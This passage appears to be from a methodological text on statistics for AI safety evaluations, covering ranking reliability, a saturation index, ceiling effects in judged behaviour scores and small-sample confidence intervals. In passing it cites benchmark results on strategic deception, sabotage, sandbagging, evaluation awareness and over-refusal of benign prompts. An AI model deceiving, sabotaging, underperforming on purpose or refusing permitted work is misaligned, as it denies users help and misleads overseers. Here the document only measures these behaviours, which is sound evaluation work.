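Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a larger effect of this kind on nine agent benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Rankings of complete agents had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models from the same data had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84, because a model's advantage under one scaffold might disappear under another. Adding tasks barely raised reliability where scaffolds were the cause of the low reliability. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an unlimited number of tasks would raise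 the reliability of the model ranking from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues advise estimating reliability again whenever the competing models change.

A behavioural evaluation that gives every model the same system prompt may rank the models well under that prompt, but a general claim about the models requires testing them under several prompts.

### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) designed the saturation index in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to be calculated from public leaderboards, which often list little more than scores. The index uses the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of test items $n$, with scores between 0 and 1.

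The calculation starts by shrinking the number of items to an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The formula for pass/fail scores then gives a standard error for the top-five gap:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives $R$, and the index is a decreasing function of $R$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

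An index of 1 means the top five are tied, and an index near 0 means the gap is large compared with the error. The label "high" starts at 0.7 and "very high" at 0.9.

If the best score is 0.99 and the fifth-best is 0.97, a benchmark with 100 items has an effective size of 10, a standard error of 0.062 and an $R$ of 0.32, so the index is about 0.90, which is very high saturation. With the same scores and 10,000 items, the effective size is 100, the standard error is 0.020 and $R$ is 1.01, so the index is about 0.36, which is moderate saturation.

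The square root has a large effect here. With all 10,000 items in the ordinary formula, the gap would be about ten standard errors, which leaves no real doubt that the models differ. Akhtar and colleagues shrink $n$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise get tiny standard errors and very low indices. As a result, $R$ no longer works as a significance test.

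Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 that were very high. When the index used $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92 with the original order), but only 18.3% kept their saturation label. The study also found lower saturation in larger test sets, but part of this result follows from the index's formula, which includes $n$.

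Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models are statistically indistinguishable, but a saturated benchmark has scores near its apparent maximum, while a stagnant one may have scores well below it. The formula doesn't make this distinction, since five models tied at 0.30 get an index of 1, just like five tied at 0.99, so a reader has to look at the scores as well. The index also ignores every model below fifth place, so it would be 1 for both sets with ties in the invented table, although each test clearly separates some models.

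$R$ is undefined when the standard error is zero. For example, if all five top models score exactly 1, the gap and its error are both zero, so $R$ is zero divided by zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator in such cases, which sensibly gives an exact tie an $R$ of 0 and an index of 1.

Using $s(1-s)$ can overstate the standard error of judged scores, because it treats each score as a mixture of passes and fails. A model that gets 0.8 on every scenario has a true standard error of zero, but $s(1-s)$ gives a large one. Akhtar and colleagues therefore say that judged scores need their own error estimates. But if the measured error is zero, the index depends heavily on the constant. If the top model always scores 0.801 and the fifth always scores 0.800, a constant of 0.01 gives an index of 0.99, while a constant of 0.0001 gives practically zero. When the errors are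 this small, it is better to report the scores themselves.

### The reliability paradox

Long before anyone tested language models, psychologists found that a task can produce a consistent effect without being a good measure of how people differ. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word is the name of a different colour. Almost every study finds this delay, but that does not show that the delay is a good measure of differences in self-control.

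Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested that inference on seven well-known tasks. Three groups of 40 to 60 or so students each did some of the tasks twice, three weeks apart. The researchers then calculated the intraclass correlation, a form of reliability that also counts shifts between sessions as error:

$$ICC = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

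By convention, 0.8 is excellent, 0.6 good and 0.4 moderate. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate groups of students.

| Measure | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Posner: benefit of a cue to where a target will appear | 0.70 |
| Stroop: delay from a conflicting colour word | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker: delay from arrows pointing the other way | 0.40 and 0.57 |
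| Stop-signal: time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 to 0.49, depending on group and method |
| SNARC: faster left-hand responses to small numbers | 0.22 |
| Navon: faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters forming it | 0 |

The Navon effect was highly robust, in that nearly everyone shows it. But its estimated reliability was zero, meaning that scores from one session did not help predict who would show a larger effect in the next.

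The low reliabilities reflect small differences between people as well as measurement error. In the first group, the flanker delay had an error of 15 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.40. Reaction time on trials without conflict had a larger error, 24 milliseconds, but a higher reliability, 0.74. Ignoring shifts between sessions, these figures imply that people differed by about 12 milliseconds in the delay and about 40 in reaction time on those trials.

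Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains the paradox by the different ways variance affects statistical power and reliability. An experiment that looks for an average effect works best when the sum of the error variance and the variance between people is small. Reliability depends on how large the variance between people is relative to the error variance. With noise of 30 milliseconds, reliability is 0.03 for individual differences of 5 milliseconds and 0.98 for differences of 200, if these figures are read as standard deviations. Experimenters who choose tasks for their robust effects therefore tend to choose tasks on which people differ little.

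If every model politely declines the same blatant request, the test gives a robust result but cannot rank the models. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* treats reliability as a property of scores from a given population, not of a task. Similarly, how well a test separates models depends on which models are tested.

Standard errors measure different things in psychology and in model evaluation. When psychologists report a small standard error for the average Stroop delay, it is small partly because people are alike. A model's standard error is calculated only from the variation in its own scores between scenarios. Small standard errors for several models are therefore weaker evidence that the models are alike than a robust psychological effect is that people are alike.

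It is also easier to run many trials on a model than on a person. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* notes that the reliability of an experimental task depends on the number of trials per person, and people get tired or improve with practice. Evaluators can give a model thousands of scenarios, each in a fresh conversation. If the between-model standard deviation is 0.02, cutting the standard error from 0.02 to 0.01 raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. This takes about four times as many independent scenarios. It works only if the models really differ and the remaining error comes from the scenarios and runs, not from the judge.

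Psychologists have also had some success improving reliability by changing the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the flanker, Simon and Stroop tasks that push people to process the conflicting information. A revised flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials each. Hedge and colleagues had used 720 trials per session for each of their flanker and Stroop tasks.

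## Ceiling effects in judged scores

Models can score close together because they behave alike, or because the scale has no room left to record how they differ. The second case is a ceiling effect when scores crowd at the top of the scale, where a slightly better model gets the same marks as a slightly worse one, and a floor effect when they crowd at the bottom. Near a ceiling, the standard errors shrink along with the gaps between models, so a results table looks more precise even though it is less informative about how the models differ.

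### How the end of a scale limits spread

No score can lie above the top of its scale or below the bottom, so every score $x$ satisfies

$$(\text{top} - x)(x - \text{bottom}) \ge 0$$

Averaged over all the scores, the left-hand side equals $(\text{top} - \text{mean})(\text{mean} - \text{bottom})$ minus the variance. That average cannot be negative either, and so

$$\text{variance} \le (\text{top} - \text{mean})(\text{mean} - \text{bottom})$$

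On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is 2.0 at a mean of 3, 1.7 at a mean of 4 and about 0.81 at a mean of 4.83. The standard deviation reaches this limit only if every score is a 1 or a 5, so for graded scores it is usually well below the limit. Pass/fail scores always reach the limit because they have no values in between. If they are scored as 0 or 1, their variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate.

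The same limit applies to the spread of the models' means. If 24 models average 4.83, the standard deviation across them cannot exceed 0.81. It would come very close to that limit if 23 models scored 5 and one scored 1, and a test with that result would identify the one bad model perfectly. To diagnose a ceiling effect, the reader therefore needs to know the lowest model's mean as well as the overall average.

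### How a gap between models shrinks

The variance limit concerns how far scores can spread. To see what happens to a given difference between two models, we need an assumption about how behaviour turns into scores. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models single answers instead of totals, supplies one. Its simplest version, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, take as their starting point, is the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model:

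$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's underlying tendency to pass and $b$ is the difficulty of the scenario. The difference $\theta - b$ is the logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in logits. Zero logits corresponds to a 50% chance of passing, and 4.6 logits to 99%.

Suppose one model is always 0.5 logits ahead of another. The table shows the gap between their pass rates at different levels, and that gap divided by its standard error with 100 independent scenarios per model.

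| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

As scores approach 100%, the standard error also shrinks, but more slowly than the gap between models' scores. A small gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, while the standard error is proportional to the square root of $p(1-p)$. At 99%, a tester would need roughly thirty times as many scenarios as at 50% to see the same underlying difference equally clearly.

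We can also ask how well the test pins down $\theta$ itself. For $n$ scenarios of equal difficulty, its standard error is approximately

$$SE_\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 100 scenarios and a 50% pass rate, the standard error is 0.050 for the pass rate and 0.2 logits for $\theta$. With a 99% pass rate, the standard error of the pass rate falls to 0.010, while that of $\theta$ rises to about 1.0 logit. A 95% interval for $\theta$ is then about four logits wide, the distance between pass rates of 50% and 98%. The standard error of 0.010 is correct for the pass rate on scenarios like these, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do on harder ones.

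Zhou and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this model to the answers of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions. On their scale, the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Most of those benchmarks use questions with right answers, and the language models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies when a judge decides which answers pass. Their version also gives each question a "feasibility", the highest pass rate that even very able models reach on it. If feasibility is below 100%, scores can cluster at a ceiling below the top of the scale.

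The Rasch model makes the strong assumptions that a single tendency produces every result in the test and that all scenarios separate models equally well. Logits also do not show whether a gap matters in practice. Going from 99% to 99.4% removes 39% of the failures, which may matter a great deal in a product that handles millions of conversations.

### Thirty-seven behaviours on one benchmark

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) offers a rare comparison between behaviours at the ceiling and behaviours far from it, with the same models and judge. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. They generated some scenarios with Bloom and Petri and wrote others by hand, partly from documented incidents. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer, and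 cites past fundraising if the model keeps objecting. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each transcript from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary) against scenario-specific criteria.

The benchmark as a whole separates models well. Mean scores run from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 216 of the 276 pairs of models (78%) differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction. Scores are closer together in the middle, where ranks 6 to 18 span only 0.55 points.

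Single behaviours vary much more. The table lists four of the easiest and four of the hardest. The last column gives each behaviour's loading, which is its correlation with a general factor that Petrova and Burden extracted from the scores.

| Behaviour | Mean | Lowest model | Highest model | Range | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Harmful content | 4.65 | 3.79 | 4.79 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
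| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 4.22 | 4.94 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Self-preferential bias | 4.58 | 4.15 | 4.88 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 1.32 | 5.00 | 3.68 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | 3.07 | 2.24 | 4.68 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 1.28 | 4.96 | 3.68 | 0.96 |
| Privacy protection | 2.56 | 1.22 | 5.00 | 3.78 | 0.81 |

Higher scores are better for every behaviour. A 5 for evaluation awareness, for instance, means that the model behaved properly even when it could tell it was being tested. The benchmark averages about 24 scenarios per behaviour. If evaluation awareness has that many, the 0.60 gap between the best and worst models' average scores amounts to about 14 points in total, or three to four outright failures.

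We can tighten the variance limit by using the lowest and highest model means in place of 1 and 5. The standard deviation across models is then at most 0.27 for evaluation awareness and at most 1.81 for privacy protection.

Privacy protection also shows that a model's own standard error is a poor guide to whether a test can tell models apart. This behaviour separates the 24 models most widely, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet's standard error on it must have been zero. Its mean was 5.00, and the whole safety category, which includes privacy protection, has 104 scenarios. Every score must therefore have been a 5, because even a single 4 would have lowered the mean to 4.99 or less.

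On harmful content, the best model scored only 4.79, so the scores there crowd together below the top mark. Perhaps nearly every model loses points on a few scenarios, or the judge seldom gives a refusal full marks. Judges do differ in how high they score. When Petrova and Burden had three models score the same set of about 450 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave an average of 3.43.

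Petrova and Burden suggest that the high scores could mean either that current models handle these behaviours reliably or that the scenarios are too easy. Bloom's results for self-preferential bias give some support to the second explanation. On Bloom's suite, the elicitation rate was 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 and above 0.5 for most GPT models. On Petrova and Burden's scenarios, all 24 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, averaged at least 4.15 out of 5. The two tests define the behaviour differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a ceiling on one set of scenarios need not carry over to another set with the same name.

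#### Scenarios on which all models tie

On 27 of the 904 scenarios, every model received the same score. Petrova and Burden dropped these before looking for common factors.

Three per cent may look reassuring beside the Indian financial regulation benchmark, where twelve models answered 36% of the questions identically. But 24 models have to agree exactly on a five-point scale for a scenario to count. One on which 23 models score 5 and one scores 4 is nearly as uninformative, and it escapes the count. (A tie need not be at the top either. All the models may have failed.)

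#### The general factor

Petrova and Burden also asked whether models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on others. They ran a principal component analysis on the 37 behaviours, which finds the weighted combinations that capture the most variation between models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. They interpret the first as a general alignment factor, but warn that the structure may not be stable with 24 models and 37 behaviours.

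Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and evaluation awareness are both at the ceiling, and their loadings, 0.23 and 0.37, are among the weakest. Sandbagging's low loading may reflect noise rather than a separate trait largely unrelated to honesty or deception. The analysis standardises every behaviour to the same spread, so small and possibly random differences near the top count as much as large differences elsewhere. Noise weakens correlations. If a behaviour's model means have a reliability of 0.25, their expected correlation with even a perfectly measured factor is at most $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

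A ceiling can't explain every weak loading. Resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, has a loading of 0.49, even though its mean is only 3.17 and its range is 2.96. Harmful content has a loading of 0.66 despite its ceiling. For sandbagging and evaluation awareness, these scores can't distinguish an independent trait from a test that barely measured one.

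### ANIMA by dimension

ANIMA's documentation is inconsistent about whether 0 or 1 is the good score. If 0 were good, all four models in the published results would have failed nearly every control question, showing moral concern for things that cannot plausibly be sentient. So a higher score is almost certainly better, which would mean UK AISI's description of the scoring is backwards.

The table below gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models on each of six dimensions, and the range between them in logits, calculated as if the scores were pass rates.

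| Dimension | Lowest | Highest | Range | Range in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control questions | 0.971 | 1 | 0.029 | Undefined |
| Prejudice avoidance | 0.921 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.7 |
| Epistemic humility | 0.810 | 0.933 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| Harm minimisation | 0.669 | 0.915 | 0.246 | 1.7 |
| Scope sensitivity | 0.414 | 0.641 | 0.227 | 0.9 |
| Sentience acknowledgement | 0.388 | 0.550 | 0.162 | 0.7 |

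The models' scores are spread about six times as widely on harm minimisation as on prejudice avoidance when measured in points, but only 2.3 times as widely in logits. The ceiling therefore accounts for much of the difference. Sentience acknowledgement has four times the range of prejudice avoidance in points, but about the same range in logits. The logit figures near the top of the scale are less reliable because each rests on few failures. The published table has no standard errors and comes from an older version of the questions.

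The four means on the control questions are near 1 by design, and they match what zero, one, one and two failures in 70 judgments would produce. If they arose roughly that way, first and last place differ by two judgments. GPT-5 mini comes last on these questions and first overall, but a difference of two judgments is too small to show whether that reflects a real trade-off.

### Repeated scenarios and human raters

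The variance limit sets only the maximum spread. Actual scores followed the same shape in Bloom's repeated-scenario experiment, where runs varied most in scenarios with middling averages. Gupta and colleagues also used Bloom to write five variants of each of ten base scenarios. The standard deviation again formed an upside-down U when plotted against the average score.

A bounded scale limits how much scores can vary when their average is near either end. On Bloom's scale of 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 at an average of 5.5, but no higher than 2.1 at an average of 9.5. Gupta and colleagues describe the scenarios with middling scores as inherently unstable. They may be, but this limit would explain some of the difference in variance between those scenarios and the ones with extreme scores. Low variance at the extremes is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour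 is more settled there.

A tester who removes unstable scenarios to get cleaner results may remove the ones that best separate the models. The better criterion is how much a scenario's scores differ between models. The ideal scenario gives one model consistently low scores and another consistently high scores, so it would look stable for each model on its own.

Human raters' scores follow roughly the same pattern. In Petrova and Burden's study, five people rated each of 50 transcripts. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.33 on clear failures, 1.01 on borderline cases and 0.67 on passes.

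Crowded scores also affect measures of agreement between raters. For MANTA, the multi-turn test of animal welfare reasoning, four experts rated 40 scenarios from 1 to 5. They were rating the scenarios themselves, not any model's answers. Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, report these results:

| Quality rated | Mean | Standard deviation | Pairs within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
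|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 4.12 | 0.98 | 72% | 0.12 |
| Welfare stake | 4.48 | 0.80 | 84% | 0.04 |
| Sounds human | 4.58 | 0.68 | 89% | 0.00 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than they would if their scores were shuffled among the scenarios. Luong and colleagues attribute the low alpha values to ceiling compression and note that raters seldom differed by more than a point.

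That explanation identifies the cause correctly but understates the consequence. Suppose two raters each give a 5 to a random 80% of scenarios and a 4 to the rest. They will always be within one point of each other and will agree exactly about 68% of the time, yet alpha will be about zero, because neither rater's scores help predict the other's. The MANTA ratings support the claim that most of the scenarios are good, but they provide little evidence about which scenarios are better than others.

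The ceiling explanation is also weaker for realism. More than a quarter of the rater pairs differed by at least two points, and with a standard deviation of 0.98, the scores varied enough for agreement to show. When three other experts rated how well Claude Opus 4.7 held its position in MANTA conversations, alpha was again close to zero (0.02 to 0.06). However, Luong and colleagues attribute this mainly to one reviewer who scored about 0.21 lower than the others on a scale from 0 to 1.

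### Visible signs of a ceiling

An interval of the form "mean ± error" that runs past the end of the scale is one sign of a ceiling effect, and readers can spot it without access to the individual scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, gives a harmless response rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% on single-turn child safety requests, an interval that reaches 100.05%. The same column lists Claude Opus 5 at 100%, with no error given.

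The table lists this and other signs, along with things besides a ceiling that could produce them.

| Sign | Example | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of a model's responses get the top mark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet on privacy protection | That model alone is at the top |
| All model means lie close to the same end | Evaluation awareness, 4.40 to 5.00 | The models really are alike |
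| An interval runs past the end of the scale | 99.90% ± 0.15% | Too few scenarios |
| Every model gets the same score on many scenarios | 27 of 904 scenarios | Scenarios too hard for all, or a judge that gives one score |
| Raters are nearly always within a point, but alpha is near zero | MANTA's ratings of how human a scenario sounds | Raters who apply different standards |
| A behaviour correlates weakly with related ones | Sandbagging | A separate trait, or noisy scoring |

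Several of these together make a fairly strong case. None of them shows whether the models would still tie on harder scenarios.

### Good behaviour and regressions

A developer might reply that a ceiling score is the goal, because a model should not help with any dangerous requests, even if helping with a few would make the evaluation more informative. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation on a valid benchmark can mean that the task is solved.

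A test at the ceiling can still catch a regression, because scores have far more room to fall than to rise. In the Rasch model, a model at 99% that gets worse by two logits drops to 93%, while one that improves by two logits gains less than a point. In a real example from the Fable 5.1 system card, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73) of harmful single-turn requests across all policy areas when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. Four other recent Claude models scored between 96.3% and 97.1%. Most of the gap to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades this test strictly to see more kinds of failure, which also keeps scores slightly below the ceiling.

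A developer can check whether a ceiling reflects good behaviour by making the test harder. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On the standard test, the model gave a harmless response to 99.64% of harmful requests (± 0.05). Anthropic called the test nearly saturated but "still helpful for identifying clear regressions", and kept it. Anthropic also generated 140,000 new prompts, half harmful and half benign, to use alongside its 6,000 handwritten ones. It disguised the intent of harmful requests and added elaborate justifications or academic framing to harmless ones.

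Scores on the harmful half of the new set stayed near the ceiling. Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%, compared with 99.11% on the English prompts in the old test (the new set is in English only). Either the model handles disguised requests well or these disguises did not make the requests much harder. Opus 4.5 scored 0.10 points higher than Opus 4.6. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many prompts, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found no meaningful difference in safety.

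On the benign half, the share of refusals changed dramatically for some models:

| Model | Refusals, old test in English | Refusals, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 8.50% |

All four models had scored at the floor on the old prompts, and their order reversed on the new ones. This reversal fits poorly with the Rasch model, in which harder scenarios widen the gaps between models but never change their order. Anthropic's explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 treats a detailed backstory as a possible attempt to deceive it, whereas Opus 4.6 looks at the information requested. The old prompts had little backstory, so this difference couldn't show up. More prompts of the old kind would have measured the tiny gaps more precisely but still given the opposite ranking to the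 new prompts.

Longer conversations can also expose failures. For suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% of single requests without a system prompt, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of multi-turn conversations (± 14). The two figures come from different rubrics, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure. Still, a reader who took the single-turn ceiling as evidence of good behaviour in general would have been badly misled. The multi-turn test doesn't rank the models well either, since the five Claude models compared scored from 54% to 69%, with margins of 9 to 14 points.

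OpenAI separates estimating how common violations are from telling models apart. For the estimate, it uses prompts that represent ordinary traffic. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. Such an estimate is useful even if it is the same for every model.

OpenAI tracks progress with what its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls Production Benchmarks. It introduced them because its older tests had become "relatively saturated", and built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly. GPT-5.5 Instant scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the eight categories, which leaves plenty of room for differences. Yet a paired test found a significant difference from the previous model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in only two categories. The 5.1-point drop on sexual content was significant but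 the 7.7-point drop on hate was not, presumably because the hate category has fewer prompts.

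## How many scores are needed before a standard error can be trusted

The formula for a standard error uses the standard deviation of the same scores that produced the mean. A new set of scenarios would change both the mean and the standard deviation, so the standard error is itself an estimate. With few scenarios, or with scores near either end of the scale, it can be zero even though the mean is still uncertain.

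### The error of a standard deviation

For scores from a normal distribution, the chi-squared distribution gives a range for the true standard deviation, as the university teaching text *Interval estimation for the variance* explains. If $s$ is the observed standard deviation of $n$ scores and $\sigma$ the true one, the 95% range is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

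Here $\chi^2_{0.975}$ and $\chi^2_{0.025}$ are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table gives the range as multiples of $s$. Its last column gives the Student's t multiplier that replaces 1.96.

| Scenarios | Lowest plausible $\sigma$ | Highest plausible $\sigma$ | t multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 2.26 |
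| 30 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.98 |

The same multiples apply to the standard error, so a standard error of 0.02 from five scenarios is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.012 to 0.057. Estimating the standard error to within 10% takes about 190 scenarios. The t multiplier allows for this uncertainty when scores are roughly normal, but not when the observed standard deviation is zero, because multiplying zero by 2.78 still gives an interval of zero width.

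Near a ceiling, these ranges are too narrow. For reasonably large samples, the typical relative error of $s$ is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa - 1}{n}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from a few extreme scores. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so with 100 scores $s$ is typically off by 7%. Pass/fail scores with a true pass rate of 99% have a kurtosis of 98, and the typical error rises to 49%. Nearly all the variance comes from the rare failures, and a sample of 100 may easily contain none of them or three.

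The errors in the mean and the standard deviation are also correlated. A sample that happens to miss the failures gives a mean that is too high and a standard error that is too small.

### Twenty scenarios without a failure

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios of some kind, and a tester runs 20 of them. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

So more than a third of the time, the tester will report a pass rate of 1.00 with a standard error of exactly zero because the sample was too small to contain the behaviour. The software and the judge will both have worked properly, unlike in the cases where a parser or a cache produces the zero.

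This happens on real benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed error bars for a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which a model spells out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual intervals shrank to zero width and others extended past the end of the scale. The same happened on a 15-question competition mathematics test, where the bootstrap intervals also shrank to zero width.

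What can the tester conclude from 20 clean scenarios? One approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. If $p$ is the failure rate, this means solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

When $p$ is small, the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. The upper bound is therefore close to $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 20 scenarios it gives 15% (the exact solution is 14%). Claiming a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a failure, and claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

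Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy on Bloom came from 300 transcripts. If none of them reached the threshold and the scenarios were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate.

The rule also works for graded scores if the tester counts any score below the top mark as the event. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged a perfect 5 for privacy protection in Petrova and Burden's benchmark. If that average came from 24 scenarios, up to 12% of similar scenarios could score below 5. Even if all of those scored 1, the true mean would be about 4.5, still far above the weakest model's.

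### Intervals that still work after a perfect record

The rule of three applies only when there are no failures (or no passes). Three other methods cover every result, including a perfect one.

The Wilson interval changes one step of the usual calculation. The simple formula measures the distance between the observed pass rate $\hat{p}$ and the true rate $p$ using a standard error computed at $\hat{p}$. Wilson's method computes it at $p$ instead, and keeps every value of $p$ that satisfies

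$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$. With $z = 1.96$, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

If every scenario passes, Wilson's interval runs from $n/(n + 3.84)$ to 1. The lower end is 0.84 for 20 out of 20 and 0.96 for 100 out of 100. For 99 out of 100, Wilson's interval runs from 0.946 to 0.998, while the simple interval runs from 0.970 to 1.010.

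The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains every rate that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject given the observed count. At least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

A Beta posterior comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown pass rate as something with a probability distribution. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after $k$ passes and $n-k$ failures the distribution is

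$$\text{Beta}(1 + k,\; 1 + n - k)$$

The ends of the interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior distribution for the pass rate. After 20 passes out of 20, these are 0.839 and 0.999. The interval excludes 1, so a tester who thinks the model may never fail should report only a lower bound.

The table shows the lower bound on the pass rate after a perfect record. The rule of three is tighter for larger samples because it is a one-sided bound, but it is a poor approximation for five scenarios.

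| Passes | Simple formula | Rule of three | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rule of three is handy for checking a published table by mental arithmetic. Wilson is a good default for one model's pass rate, and the Python library SciPy can compute it. Clopper-Pearson is better when someone will rely on the bound, for instance to certify that a failure rate is below some limit, because its coverage never drops below 95%.

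The Beta posterior is most useful for questions about more than one rate. To compare two models, a tester can draw a few thousand values from each model's posterior and subtract one set from the other. If both models pass 20 of 20 scenarios, the simple formula gives a difference of zero with no uncertainty. If the models were tested on separate sets of scenarios, the Beta posteriors give a 95% interval of about −0.13 to +0.13 for the difference, so the models could still differ by a lot.

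The same draws give the probability that one model is better than the other. In the earlier example, where one model passed 80 of 100 scenarios and another passed 70, the probability that the first is better is about 95%. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the gap doesn't separate the models, because the earlier test allowed for a gap in either direction and the 95% is for one direction only.

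### How often the intervals contain the truth

The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. The theorem doesn't give the number of draws needed. Bowyer and colleagues tested how the interval performs at different sample sizes by simulation, where the true pass rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

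With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model and Bayesian intervals for comparing models.

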